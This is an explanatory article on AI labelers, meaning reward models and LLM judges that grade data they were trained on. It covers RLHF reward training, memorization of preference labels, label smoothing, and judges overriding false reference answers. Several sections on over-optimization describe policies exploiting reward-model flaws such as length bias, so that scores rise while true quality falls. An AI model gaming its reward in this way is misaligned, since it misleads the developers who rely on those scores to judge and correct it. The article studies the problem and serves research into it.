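# AI labelers that grade data they were trained on

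## How AI labelers work and how they come to grade data they have seen

An AI labeler is a model whose output developers use as a label, a score or a reward when they train another model. Much of what a modern chatbot learns after its first training on raw text comes from feedback of this kind. Producing that feedback means deciding which of two answers is better many thousands of times, which software does far more cheaply than people. A labeler often has to grade material that was in its own training data. This material may be the question, the answer, or the same two answers with a verdict attached. Such earlier contact is called exposure. It can make a verdict worse or, in some cases, better, and developers usually can't tell which from the verdict alone.

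### One pair through the pipeline

The usual pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early, well-documented use, in which researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, which serves as the prompt, a twenty-year-old man is about to go to the beach on a first date and asks for tips. One model's summary says that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring. Another's adds that it is his first date ever, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. If a hired labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks the second, the two summaries and that choice form a preference pair.

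The verdict carries little information. Labelers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but training usually keeps only which answer won. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the winner is only the better of the two answers shown, and both may be wrong.

Next comes the reward model. This is a language model with a changed last layer, so that it gives a prompt and an answer a single number for quality. It learns from the pairs by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

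p(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted probability that the chosen answer wins depends only on the margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that the chosen answer wins, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. This loss never reaches zero, so each further training step on the beach pair widens its margin a little. The formula has no term for whether the labeler was right, so if the labeler clicked on the worse summary, training widens the margin in that summary's favor in the same way.

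The policy, the model that will write summaries for users, is trained last. It writes a new summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point, partly to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had trained on. Some of the similarity between what a reward model trains on and what it grades is therefore deliberate, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

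The simplest measure of a reward model's quality is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Training accuracy is that share on the pairs it learned from, and held-out accuracy is the share on pairs kept out of its training. Only held-out accuracy estimates how well it will do on new pairs. Human disagreement limits how high that figure can reasonably be expected to go. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. A reward model that matched 95% of such labels in training would have matched many that a second careful reader would have reversed.

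Developers most commonly train a reward model for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). But a model can train on the same answer several times in one pass. If a labeler ranks nine answers to a prompt, the ranking yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. Lambert describes a reward model that overfit when such pairs were shuffled into one dataset. Its developers fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

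Held-out data can also wear out. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on pairs that language models had labeled and validated them on pairs that people had checked, which sounds like a clean separation. But the human-checked pairs also decided which version of the reward model to keep, steered the search for new training pairs toward its weak spots, and served as worked examples for the language models doing the labeling. Accuracy on those pairs is then a somewhat flattering estimate, even though the reward model never trained on them. (The team's main results come from seven outside benchmarks.)

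### Judges and AI feedback

The other common labeler is a judge, a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare answers. It needs no preference pairs of its own. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt tells the judge to compare two answers, briefly explain the comparison, ignore the answers' order and length, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie.

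Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human verdicts with AI ones. Anthropic introduced the term in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. A reward model learns from the resulting preference pairs, and the rest of the pipeline is unchanged. RLAIF is attractive mostly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. This matters when a labeler has been trained on the data it grades, because different people's mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset, but an error that comes from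 one labeler's training history recurs wherever that history is relevant.

The developer of a reward model at least has a list of the pairs used to train it. A judge is first trained on an enormous body of raw text (pretraining), and a developer who rents the judge from another company usually can't search that text.

### Five kinds of exposure

A labeler can have met at least five different things:

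- The labeled pair itself: a reward model trained on the two beach summaries and their verdict, and now scores the same two summaries.
- The prompt alone: that reward model scores a third summary of the beach post, which the policy has only just written.
- The correct answer: a judge grades a solution to a competition problem whose official solution was in its pretraining text.
- The author's style: a judge grades an essay that it wrote itself, or that a closely related model wrote.
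- The test that certifies the labeler: a reward model gets a high score on a public benchmark whose pairs were in its training data.

These kinds of exposure affect a labeler's verdicts differently. A labeler that has trained on the pair tends to repeat the stored label, right or wrong, with more confidence than is warranted. If a reward model has seen only the prompt, it has no stored label for the new summary, so any effect must come from what it learned about that post. Exposure to the correct answer may well help, since a grader that has the right solution can catch mistakes it would otherwise miss. Exposure to the test changes no individual verdict, but it undermines the evidence of the labeler's quality that developers rely on when they choose one. Liu and colleagues call the benchmark RewardBench the standard for assessing reward models, and found that gains on it from about 80 to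 above 90 did not reliably carry over to other tests. This is not necessarily due to contamination, since a narrow test would produce the same pattern.

The remedies also differ. Cross-fitting, in which each part of a dataset is labeled by a model trained only on the other parts, removes exposure to the pair. It also removes exposure to the prompt if all pairs from one prompt stay in the same part. It does not remove exposure from pretraining, because every model starts from the same pretrained base, or exposure to style, which is spread across the whole dataset. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) scored the same pairs with reward models that had trained on them and with others that had not. In a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, scores depended strongly on which chatbot had written the answer, even on held-out pairs. The reward models received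 only the text, with no field naming the chatbot.

An experiment that compares "seen" with "unseen" examples has to specify what was seen. Two groups of pairs, one from the reward model's preference data and one from outside it, may be equally familiar from pretraining. In that case, the difference between them measures only exposure to the labeled pairs.

### How the data comes back

Exact pairs come back mostly through housekeeping. Preference data is noisy, and a trained reward model is the handiest tool for cleaning it up.

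Relabeling is the clearest case of a model grading data it was trained on. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) train the model on the data in each epoch and then use its predictions to update the labels, replacing a hard label such as "B wins" with a soft one such as "B wins with probability 0.8". The new labels are all in-sample, meaning that the labeler had trained on the examples. Zhu and colleagues report better reward models than the standard procedure gives, and their analysis shows that the method largely ignores comparisons with too little data behind them. This is presumably possible because the labels start to soften while the model's prediction on a rare comparison is still near even. A model that had already fitted the comparison would return the old label.

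Filtering keeps or drops pairs according to the labeler's confidence. One recent version needs no separate reward model because it builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the stored pairs and computes an implied reward from how far the policy has raised or lowered an answer's probability. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), the model relabels noisy training pairs using the gap between two implied rewards, and drops any pair on which its confidence falls below a threshold. The risk is that if the model has already learned a wrong label, it will be confident about that pair, and the pair will pass the filter still mislabeled.

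Other filters keep the hard examples. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates altered versions of preference pairs and keeps those on which a baseline reward model is unsure or wrong. If the baseline had trained on the originals, the altered pairs would be near copies of pairs it had already seen, and the filter could discard useful examples because they looked too easy. In other pipelines, the same exposure can preserve bad labels.

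In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's soft labels. The two often share a training dataset, in which case the teacher labels only data it was trained on. Large-scale data cleaning does not always involve this overlap. In the second stage of their pipeline, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select, from tens of millions of pairs, those that needed no new label. These pairs were separate from the ones in the first stage. Both pools came from public collections, so they may share near duplicates, but this is not a clear case of a model grading its own training data.

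In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers as it trains, so only the prompts are reused from the reward model's training data. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, note that most work takes the prompts for this stage either from that data or from a general pool of user questions. When they compared DPO with PPO, a standard online algorithm, they drew the policy's prompts from the same dataset they had used to train the reward model. *AutoRule* (2025) likewise runs its reinforcement learning on the training split of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Training still worked with the reused prompts in the 2024 comparison, where PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. But Ivison and colleagues had no otherwise identical run with a reward model that hadn't been trained on those prompts, so the result cannot show whether the reuse did any harm.

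A new answer can also closely resemble an old one. Lambert explains that developers try to collect preference pairs on answers from the model they are training, or from closely related models, because such data works better. Early in reinforcement learning, the policy is still close to that model, so some of its new summaries of the beach post may differ from a stored one by only a few words.

### Overfitting and over-optimization

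Reward models can fail in two similar ways, overfitting and over-optimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. In over-optimization, the policy exploits flaws in the reward model, so its scores keep rising while the quality people care about stalls and then falls. Lambert distinguishes the two by whether the task stays the same and only the data changes, as in overfitting, or the score was never quite the right target, as in over-optimization.

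Stiennon and colleagues found that a reward model's flaws can persist on new data. They had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. Their larger model did so for 82.8% of all edits, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people, but for only 62.6% of edits that shortened the summary, against 76.4% for people. This bias toward length appeared on examples the model had never trained on, so using the model to label only held-out data would not remove it. The policies did learn to write longer summaries. In a separate experiment with an earlier reward model, light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

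The two failures can make each other worse. Zhu and colleagues work through a toy problem with three options, where the first is best. The data compares the first and second options a thousand times and the first and third only once. That single comparison comes out wrong with probability 0.27. When it does, the reward model overfits to that one label, because the training loss is lowest if the third option's score is infinitely far above the first's. A policy that follows the scores then exploits this error by settling on the third option.

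This overlap makes some experiments hard to interpret. In 2022, Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one model while scoring it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Two models trained on random halves of one dataset share most of their systematic biases, including length bias, so a gap between their scores mainly reflects errors peculiar to one half. The policy was exploiting something, and Lambert treats the result as over-optimization, but it is much closer to overfitting. A 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 9*, avoids this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human preferences to label all the data. Smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the policy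 trains only against the smaller models. Any departure from the gold model then counts as an error, even if a second small model would share it. The small models' scores kept climbing while the gold score peaked and fell, and the fall came later and was more gradual when the small model was larger.

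## What a reward model memorizes from its preference data

Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and a dataset holds one labeler's verdict on the pair. The ideal margin is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a 70% chance that A wins. Training can't find that margin from a single label, because widening the margin in favor of the labeler's choice always lowers the loss. If the labeler picked A, the loss on the pair is 0.36 at a margin of 0.85, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4.

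More labels on the same pair would limit the margin between the two scores. If ten people had voted and seven had preferred A to B, the best fit for that pair would be a margin of about 0.85. When there is only one vote, the other pairs usually limit the margin. If A is the shorter and blunter answer, the labels on thousands of other short, blunt answers limit how far its score can rise. Memorization begins when the model can fit the pair using something peculiar to it, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, because the other labels then don't limit the margin.

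If the model memorizes the pair and reaches a margin of 4, it assigns 98% probability to whichever answer the labeler picked, and 30% of the time that is the answer most people like less. Averaged over both cases, its expected loss on a new person's verdict is 1.70, which is much worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring the two answers equally. The ideal margin would give 0.61. Accuracy suffers less: the model agrees with a new person 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that had learned to favor A.

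A 70–30 split among labelers is not unusual. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. If every pair were equally contested, those figures would correspond to splits of roughly three to one and five to one. Real datasets presumably mix near-unanimous pairs with evenly split ones.

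Whether a reward model assigns such high confidence to a bad label depends on how closely training has fitted the model to that label. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, shuffling the order each time. For every training pair, they averaged the ten models' margins (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's). About a quarter of the averages were negative, so on those pairs the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though each had been trained on the opposite label.

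GPT-4's verdicts suggest that the models were mostly right. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average margins, 54% of those with margins near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. When Wang and colleagues trained new reward models on only the lowest-margin training pairs, these models did worse than chance, but reversing the labels made the same pairs useful. A reward model can therefore flag a wrong label in a pair it was trained on, unless it has fitted that pair closely. Ten models that had fitted every label would have flagged none of them as wrong.

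When a reward model was trained only on the tenth of the data with the largest margins, its training loss quickly fell almost to zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues think it had learned surface patterns, which are enough to separate pairs with such large margins.

### Scoring the same pair with and without exposure

A high score on a training pair could come from memory or from a general rule that would have given the same verdict anyway. To tell these apart, Verhoeven and colleagues trained many copies of a reward model on overlapping parts of a dataset and computed, for each pair:

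counterfactual memorization = (average probability of the recorded verdict from models trained on the pair) − (average probability of the recorded verdict from models not trained on it)

In the 70–30 example, suppose models trained on the pair give the recorded verdict a probability of 98%, and models not trained on it give A a probability of 70%. Memorization is then 0.28 if the labeler picked A and 0.68 if the labeler picked B. It should be highest where a label contradicts what models trained on the rest of the data would predict.

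The study used two public datasets of people chatting with language models. PRISM has about 1,400 users from 38 countries and yields 57,900 preference pairs. Its users score every answer from 1 to 100. The answers in the first turn come from a pool of 21 chatbots, and the winning chatbot writes both answers in later turns. COMMUNITY, the balanced English part of a larger collection, has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs. Its users only mark the best of four answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of the answers in COMMUNITY, so only PRISM can be used to test whether a reward model responds to the identity of the chatbot that wrote an answer.

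Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 training subsets from each dataset, so that each preference pair was in 20 of them and missing from 5. They held out all of a user's pairs together, because a reward model trained on half of a user's verdicts might have learned that user's taste and applied it to the other half. No two users were missing together from more than three subsets.

The researchers deliberately trained each reward model for too long, three epochs, because they wanted to study memorization and earlier work on the subject had also trained past the best point. Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% by the end. The models therefore memorized more than they would have in the usual single epoch.

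A "memorization map" plots each pair by the probability the reward model gives the recorded label, with the probability after training on the pair on the horizontal axis and the probability without training on it on the vertical. Most pairs fall below the diagonal, so exposure usually helps the model reproduce the label. But most also sit close to the top right corner, where both probabilities are near 1 and the model would have predicted the label anyway. Pairs in the bottom right corner, which the model gets right only after training on them, are rare. Using in-sample labels therefore makes little difference to most of a dataset, but a developer who relabels data is mainly interested in the exceptions.

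### What the memorized pairs have in common

To find out what makes a pair prone to memorization, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer with 84 features, including length, vocabulary, emotion, politeness, refusals and flattery. They added what the datasets record about users and chatbots. A small neural network then predicted each pair's memorization from the differences between the chosen and rejected answers. On held-out pairs, it explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. To see which features mattered, they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that produced it.

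The table gives the average size of the contribution from some groups of features. "Seen" and "unseen" label predictions of the two probabilities in the formula, and "difference" labels predictions of memorization.

| Feature group | PRISM seen | PRISM unseen | PRISM difference | COMMUNITY seen | COMMUNITY unseen | COMMUNITY difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly the user preferred the chosen answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
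| Which chatbot wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Who the user was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Refusal, compliance and similar behaviors | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The study's first conclusion is that reward models memorize the wrong pairs. After training on a pair, the reward models were more confident the more strongly the user had preferred the chosen answer. On unseen PRISM pairs, the strength of the preference made almost no difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues would prefer that models apply general rules to obvious cases and memorize only subtle or controversial ones. They suggest that widening the margin on a clear-cut pair is a safe way to lower the training loss, even though it teaches the model little about new pairs.

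This conclusion is weaker than it looks. On PRISM, the training loss included the strength of the user's preference, following a recipe from Meta's Llama 2 that trains for a wider score gap on pairs that people rated further apart. Llama 2's developers found that this helps on clearly separated pairs and hurts on similar ones, so we should expect some extra memorization of strong preferences. The loss for COMMUNITY had no such term, but its users only picked a best answer, so the researchers had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several users had received. A weak preference there means that users disagreed, so the data contained opposing labels for the same answers. No model can give a high probability to both labels, which is also why a seven-to-three vote keeps the margin at 0.85.

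Memorizing strong preferences also may not harm the labels much. If someone rated one answer 95 and the other 10, most other people would probably have picked the same winner, and a margin of 4 may be about right. The other two conclusions matter more for labeling.

Reward models memorize incidental features of how a dataset was put together. On PRISM, the strongest influence on memorization was which chatbot had written the answer. The reward models ranked the chatbots much as the users did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85). When users preferred a low-ranked chatbot's answer to a high-ranked one's, reward models did somewhat worse than usual if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they hadn't. A reward model is supposed to judge the answer itself. Authorship is a reasonable clue to quality when nothing else is available, but a ranking of 21 chatbots won't help a reward model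 judge the output of a new one.

On COMMUNITY, the pairs with unusually high memorization came from users with no more than a secondary education. The reward models received no information about education, and the researchers found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. But nearly all of the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to add less educated people. Evidently, something in that wave's prompts or verdicts was different, and the reward models could reproduce its preferences only by memorizing them.

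The last conclusion is that models rely more on simple rules of thumb when they have not memorized a pair. Length and complexity influenced predictions about twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones. Models that had not been trained on a pair predicted the winner when it was the longer answer but tended to miss it when it was the shorter one, and only training on the pair corrected the error. Similarly, models readily learned to favor answers that complied with a request but had to memorize the cases in which a user preferred a refusal. In a separate analysis of features extracted from a language model's internal activity, the most heavily memorized PRISM pairs tended to have very short winning answers, sometimes a single word, but there was no clear pattern on COMMUNITY.

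A user might choose a one-word answer over a four-paragraph one because the question needs only one word, or because they clicked on the wrong answer. A reward model that trained on this pair will probably reproduce the user's choice, while one that didn't will probably pick the longer answer. An in-sample label therefore preserves both good judgments and mistakes, whereas a held-out label, such as one from cross-fitting, tends to erase both.

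Verhoeven and colleagues got these results from small reward models, which they made by training the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and adds a small set of new ones, in this case 22.5 million. Most earlier research finds that LoRA memorizes less than full training at the same level of performance, so a reward model with all its weights trained might show larger effects. The models were trained for three epochs, so a developer who stops after one might see smaller effects. The researchers repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, including each pair in eight training runs and holding it out of two. The new estimates were strongly correlated with the first set, and memorization was slightly higher. They draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

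The estimates for single pairs are noisy because each uses only five models that weren't trained on the pair. All of a user's pairs are also removed from the training data together, so the measured difference reflects training on the user's other pairs as well as on the pair itself. Verhoeven and colleagues reply that memorization varies far more among one user's pairs than between users. Differences between users are therefore unlikely to explain the patterns, but this doesn't show how large the effect of the pair alone would be.

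### When a second pass does harm

The training loss in this study fell gradually within each epoch but dropped sharply at the start of the second and third. The pattern continued in five runs that lasted ten epochs. Nothing changes at an epoch boundary except that the training pairs start repeating, so the drops reflect what the model has retained about individual pairs. The drop at the start of the second epoch shows that this retention is measurable after a single pass.

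Extra passes over the preference data can harm a reward model. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to a 6-billion-parameter reward model, but training for several epochs "quickly overfit" the model and clearly worsened its validation loss.

The strongest warning comes from *Command A* (2025), a technical report by Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. It attributes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data" to high memorization. The report gives no figures for the collapse, but Cohere designed its reward model's training to avoid one. The model first made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which an ensemble of other reward models had relabeled. It then trained on about 350,000 better pairs with a much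 lower learning rate.

Cohere also used soft labels throughout. Even its most trusted pairs had a target of 0.999 instead of 1, and trusted ties had a target of 0.5. With a target of 0.999, the loss is lowest at a margin of 6.9, which is still very large, and rises beyond that, whereas with a hard label it keeps falling as the margin grows.

One explanation for why the damage can be so sudden comes from research on models that predict clicks on advertisements, which often overfit right at the start of the second epoch. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) proposes that a model's internal representation of an example changes once the model has trained on it. Under this hypothesis, the upper layers work only with representations of new examples until the second epoch, when they receive only those of familiar examples, adapt to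 them quickly, and lose accuracy on anything new. It is not known whether this also happens in reward models, which have a different architecture.

However, many good reward models have made a second pass over their training data. The open models in *Skywork-Reward* (2024), one of which topped the RewardBench leaderboard, trained for two epochs on about 80,000 curated pairs. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to that benchmark, researchers trained many reward models with different base models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of epochs. They then selected the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of those had trained for two epochs. The researchers conclude that further epochs can sometimes help and don't inherently harm the policy trained afterward.

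Eight of the 18 winners were trained for two epochs, which is weak evidence that a second epoch helps. If it made no difference and runs of one and two epochs were about equally common, roughly half the winners would have had two epochs by chance. The count is better evidence that the second epoch was not catastrophic. The result for policies is hard to interpret because reinforcement learning gave about the same results with every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, provided that the reward model and its prompts suited the policy. A test that can't distinguish reward models with such different scores would probably miss the harm from one more epoch.

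Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure accuracy or loss. A reward model that ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, with scores 0.85 apart on every pair, has a loss of 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 4 without changing the rankings, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss doubles to 1.22. *RewardBench 2* scores five of its six categories purely by accuracy, so it would mostly miss this kind of damage. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why reinforcement learning makes answers longer, mentions reward models trained for five epochs whose accuracy on evaluation data had not fallen much.

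Whether the lost calibration matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. Picking the best of sixteen answers requires only the right order, but soft labels and confidence filters use the size of the margin, so poor calibration makes them less reliable even when accuracy stays high.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that training a Bradley-Terry reward model for more than one epoch gave a drastically higher validation loss and also a worse RewardBench score, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the decline. Yet the same project used two epochs to train another type of reward model, which predicts the numerical ratings people gave to single answers. Once a predicted rating matches the recorded one, training has no reason to change it further, whereas Bradley-Terry training can keep increasing the margin on a pair with a hard label indefinitely. That may be why a second epoch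 was less of a problem for the rating model, though the project took the two-epoch setting from earlier work and did not test this explanation.

The amount of freedom a model has to change also seems to matter. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), reward models trained with LoRA on 400,000 pairs reached their lowest validation loss during the second epoch and gained nothing from a third. The researchers gave fully trained models only one epoch because these overfit more easily. Low learning rates may have a similar effect. *Skywork-Reward* used rates of 1 to 2 millionths, compared with 9 millionths for OpenAI's 2022 reward model and a peak of 40 millionths in Cohere's first stage. (Batch sizes differed too, so the comparison is rough.)

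The damage from memorizing a label also depends on the label's quality. If everyone would pick A, a single label for A is correct, and memorizing it does little damage. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) includes very small reward models that trained for five epochs on labels without added noise. Their validation losses differed only slightly, and the differences did not predict which models a policy would later exploit. Policies exploited some models with lower losses but not the one with the highest.

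These experiments used different datasets, base models and training settings, so they can't show how much each factor contributes, but they are consistent with the 70–30 example. A second pass over the data should do the most harm when hard labels record contested verdicts and the model is flexible enough to fit them one by one.

### Softening the labels during training

Softening a single hard label keeps it from pushing the margin between two responses' scores up without limit. The simplest way is label smoothing, which replaces every target of 1 with a slightly lower number. With a target of 0.9, the ideal margin is 2.2 instead of infinity. Wang and colleagues found that soft labels substantially improved the reward model they had trained on only the most lopsided pairs, because its training loss could no longer fall to zero. However, label smoothing softens every label by the same amount,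 and a near-unanimous verdict needs less softening than a near-even split.

Iterative data smoothing, the method from Zhu and colleagues that updates the labels in each epoch, adjusts the amount automatically. Each pair's label y starts at 1, for certainty that the recorded winner is better. After training on the current labels, the algorithm updates them:

new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × sigmoid(margin)

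It then trains on the new labels and repeats. The constant β controls how fast the labels move, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.7 for language models. If the 70–30 pair has a margin of 0.4 after the first epoch, the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance, and the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.72. The ideal margin for that label is 0.94, so training no longer pushes the margin up without limit. But if the first epoch had already taken the margin to 4, the new label would be 0.99, with an ideal margin of 4.4, and the model would stay overconfident despite the smoothing.

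The method depends on how quickly the scores change relative to the labels. When the data compares two options many times, their scores reach roughly the right margin while the labels are still close to their starting values. When it compares them only once, the label drifts toward 0.5 before the scores have moved much. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting, under suitable step sizes. They also prove that the process has only one resting point, where the margin is zero and the label is 0.5. If it ran forever, the reward model would lose everything it had learned, even from well-supported comparisons.

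Someone has to decide when to stop training. The researchers checked the model against a separate validation set after each epoch and went back to the best version so far, because bad labels in one epoch could spoil the next. The method labels its own training data but relies on held-out data to detect when those labels have gone wrong.

The same analysis helps explain why stopping early works with ordinary hard labels. If all options start with equal scores, an option's score after one training step is proportional to its wins minus its losses. At that point, an option with a single lucky win can't be far ahead of one that has won hundreds of comparisons. The lucky win produces a huge margin only after many more steps.

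For their test with language models, Zhu and colleagues needed known preferences, so they treated the probabilities from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They drew a random label for each pair from those probabilities, so a 70–30 pair had a 30% chance of getting the minority label. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while with smoothing the loss kept falling until it leveled off.

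They also trained policies against the best version of each reward model. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary model but kept rising with the smoothed one. Since both reward models had learned from the same comparisons, this supports the view that memorized labels contribute to over-optimization. However, the models were small, and the purely random errors of simulated labelers are easier to correct than a bias that people share.

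Systematic errors are harder to handle for any method in which a model judges its own training data. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, studied this problem in filtering, where any mislabeled pairs a reward model keeps will strengthen its mistakes. They trained two reward models side by side and had each choose the other's training pairs, ordered from easy to hard to keep the models at a similar level. With 40% of the training labels flipped at random, the two-model method scored 74.4% on RewardBench, compared with 67.6% for a single model that filtered its own data.

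Random label flips affect the two models somewhat differently because each trains on its own selection of pairs, so one model can often detect flipped labels that the other has learned. They would probably detect much less of a bias that both share, such as length bias.

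## Judges that already know an answer to the question

A judge that grades answers to the question "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?" was almost certainly pretrained on text about Shere Khan. It has a stored fact but probably no stored verdict on the answers it is grading, unlike a reward model that trained on the same pair. It may check the answers against that fact whether or not the developer wants it to, which helps if the fact is right but does harm if it is wrong or out of date.

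Developers often put a reference answer in the judge's prompt and tell the judge to mark an answer correct if it agrees with the reference. The judge's own knowledge should then not affect the grade. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving judges references that contradicted their own knowledge.

### Grading against a false reference

For each question, Lee and colleagues replaced the original reference with a false one. In the Mowgli question, "Shere Khan" became "Bing Russell", the name of an actor. They also had GPT-4o write two full-sentence answers, one for each name. Two references and two answers make four grading tasks:

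| Reference in the prompt | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

They then compared each judge's accuracy under the two references:

accuracy gap = (accuracy with the original reference) − (accuracy with the swapped reference)

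A judge that only compares the answer with the reference has a gap of 0. A judge that ignores the reference and grades from memory would score 100% with the original reference and 0% with the swapped one, a gap of 100 points.

The study covered thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and four question sets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people and things), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). For random swaps, the researchers replaced an answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name with another's. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which the researchers kept only if none of the thirteen models judged it true.

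When the reference on SciQ was a random swap, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest drop, 59.8 points. The next table shows these results for some of the judges.

| Judge | Marked the true answer correct (should be 0%) | Marked the answer matching the reference correct (should be 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
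| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 25.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer, which is why its 49.8% score looks like guessing. It apparently required an answer to match both the reference and what it had learned in training, which no answer could do. Qwen-2.5-72B relied more on what it had learned, and usually accepted the true answer even though the reference contradicted it. The small reasoning model mostly accepted answers that matched either the reference or what it had learned. If these verdicts were used as rewards, GPT-4o would reward almost no answers to such questions, whereas Qwen-2.5-72B would mostly reward the answer it had learned.

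Random swaps probably exaggerate the role of memory. A judge can find Bing Russell an odd answer without remembering the original one, Shere Khan, and some swaps are absurd, such as the claim that there are 126 University of California schools. Plausible swaps, such as saying that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes, are a better test and more like the errors in real reference answers. Judges lost far fewer points on these. GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ, but on the other three datasets every judge except GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lost less than 6.

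### When a judge overrides the reference

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' own knowledge. Their most direct evidence is a control that used each judge's own answers as the swapped references. They asked each judge the questions without any reference and kept the questions where its answer differed from the dataset's. With these references, the accuracy gap on NQ-Open nearly disappeared. The judges could evidently follow swapped references that matched their own answers, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

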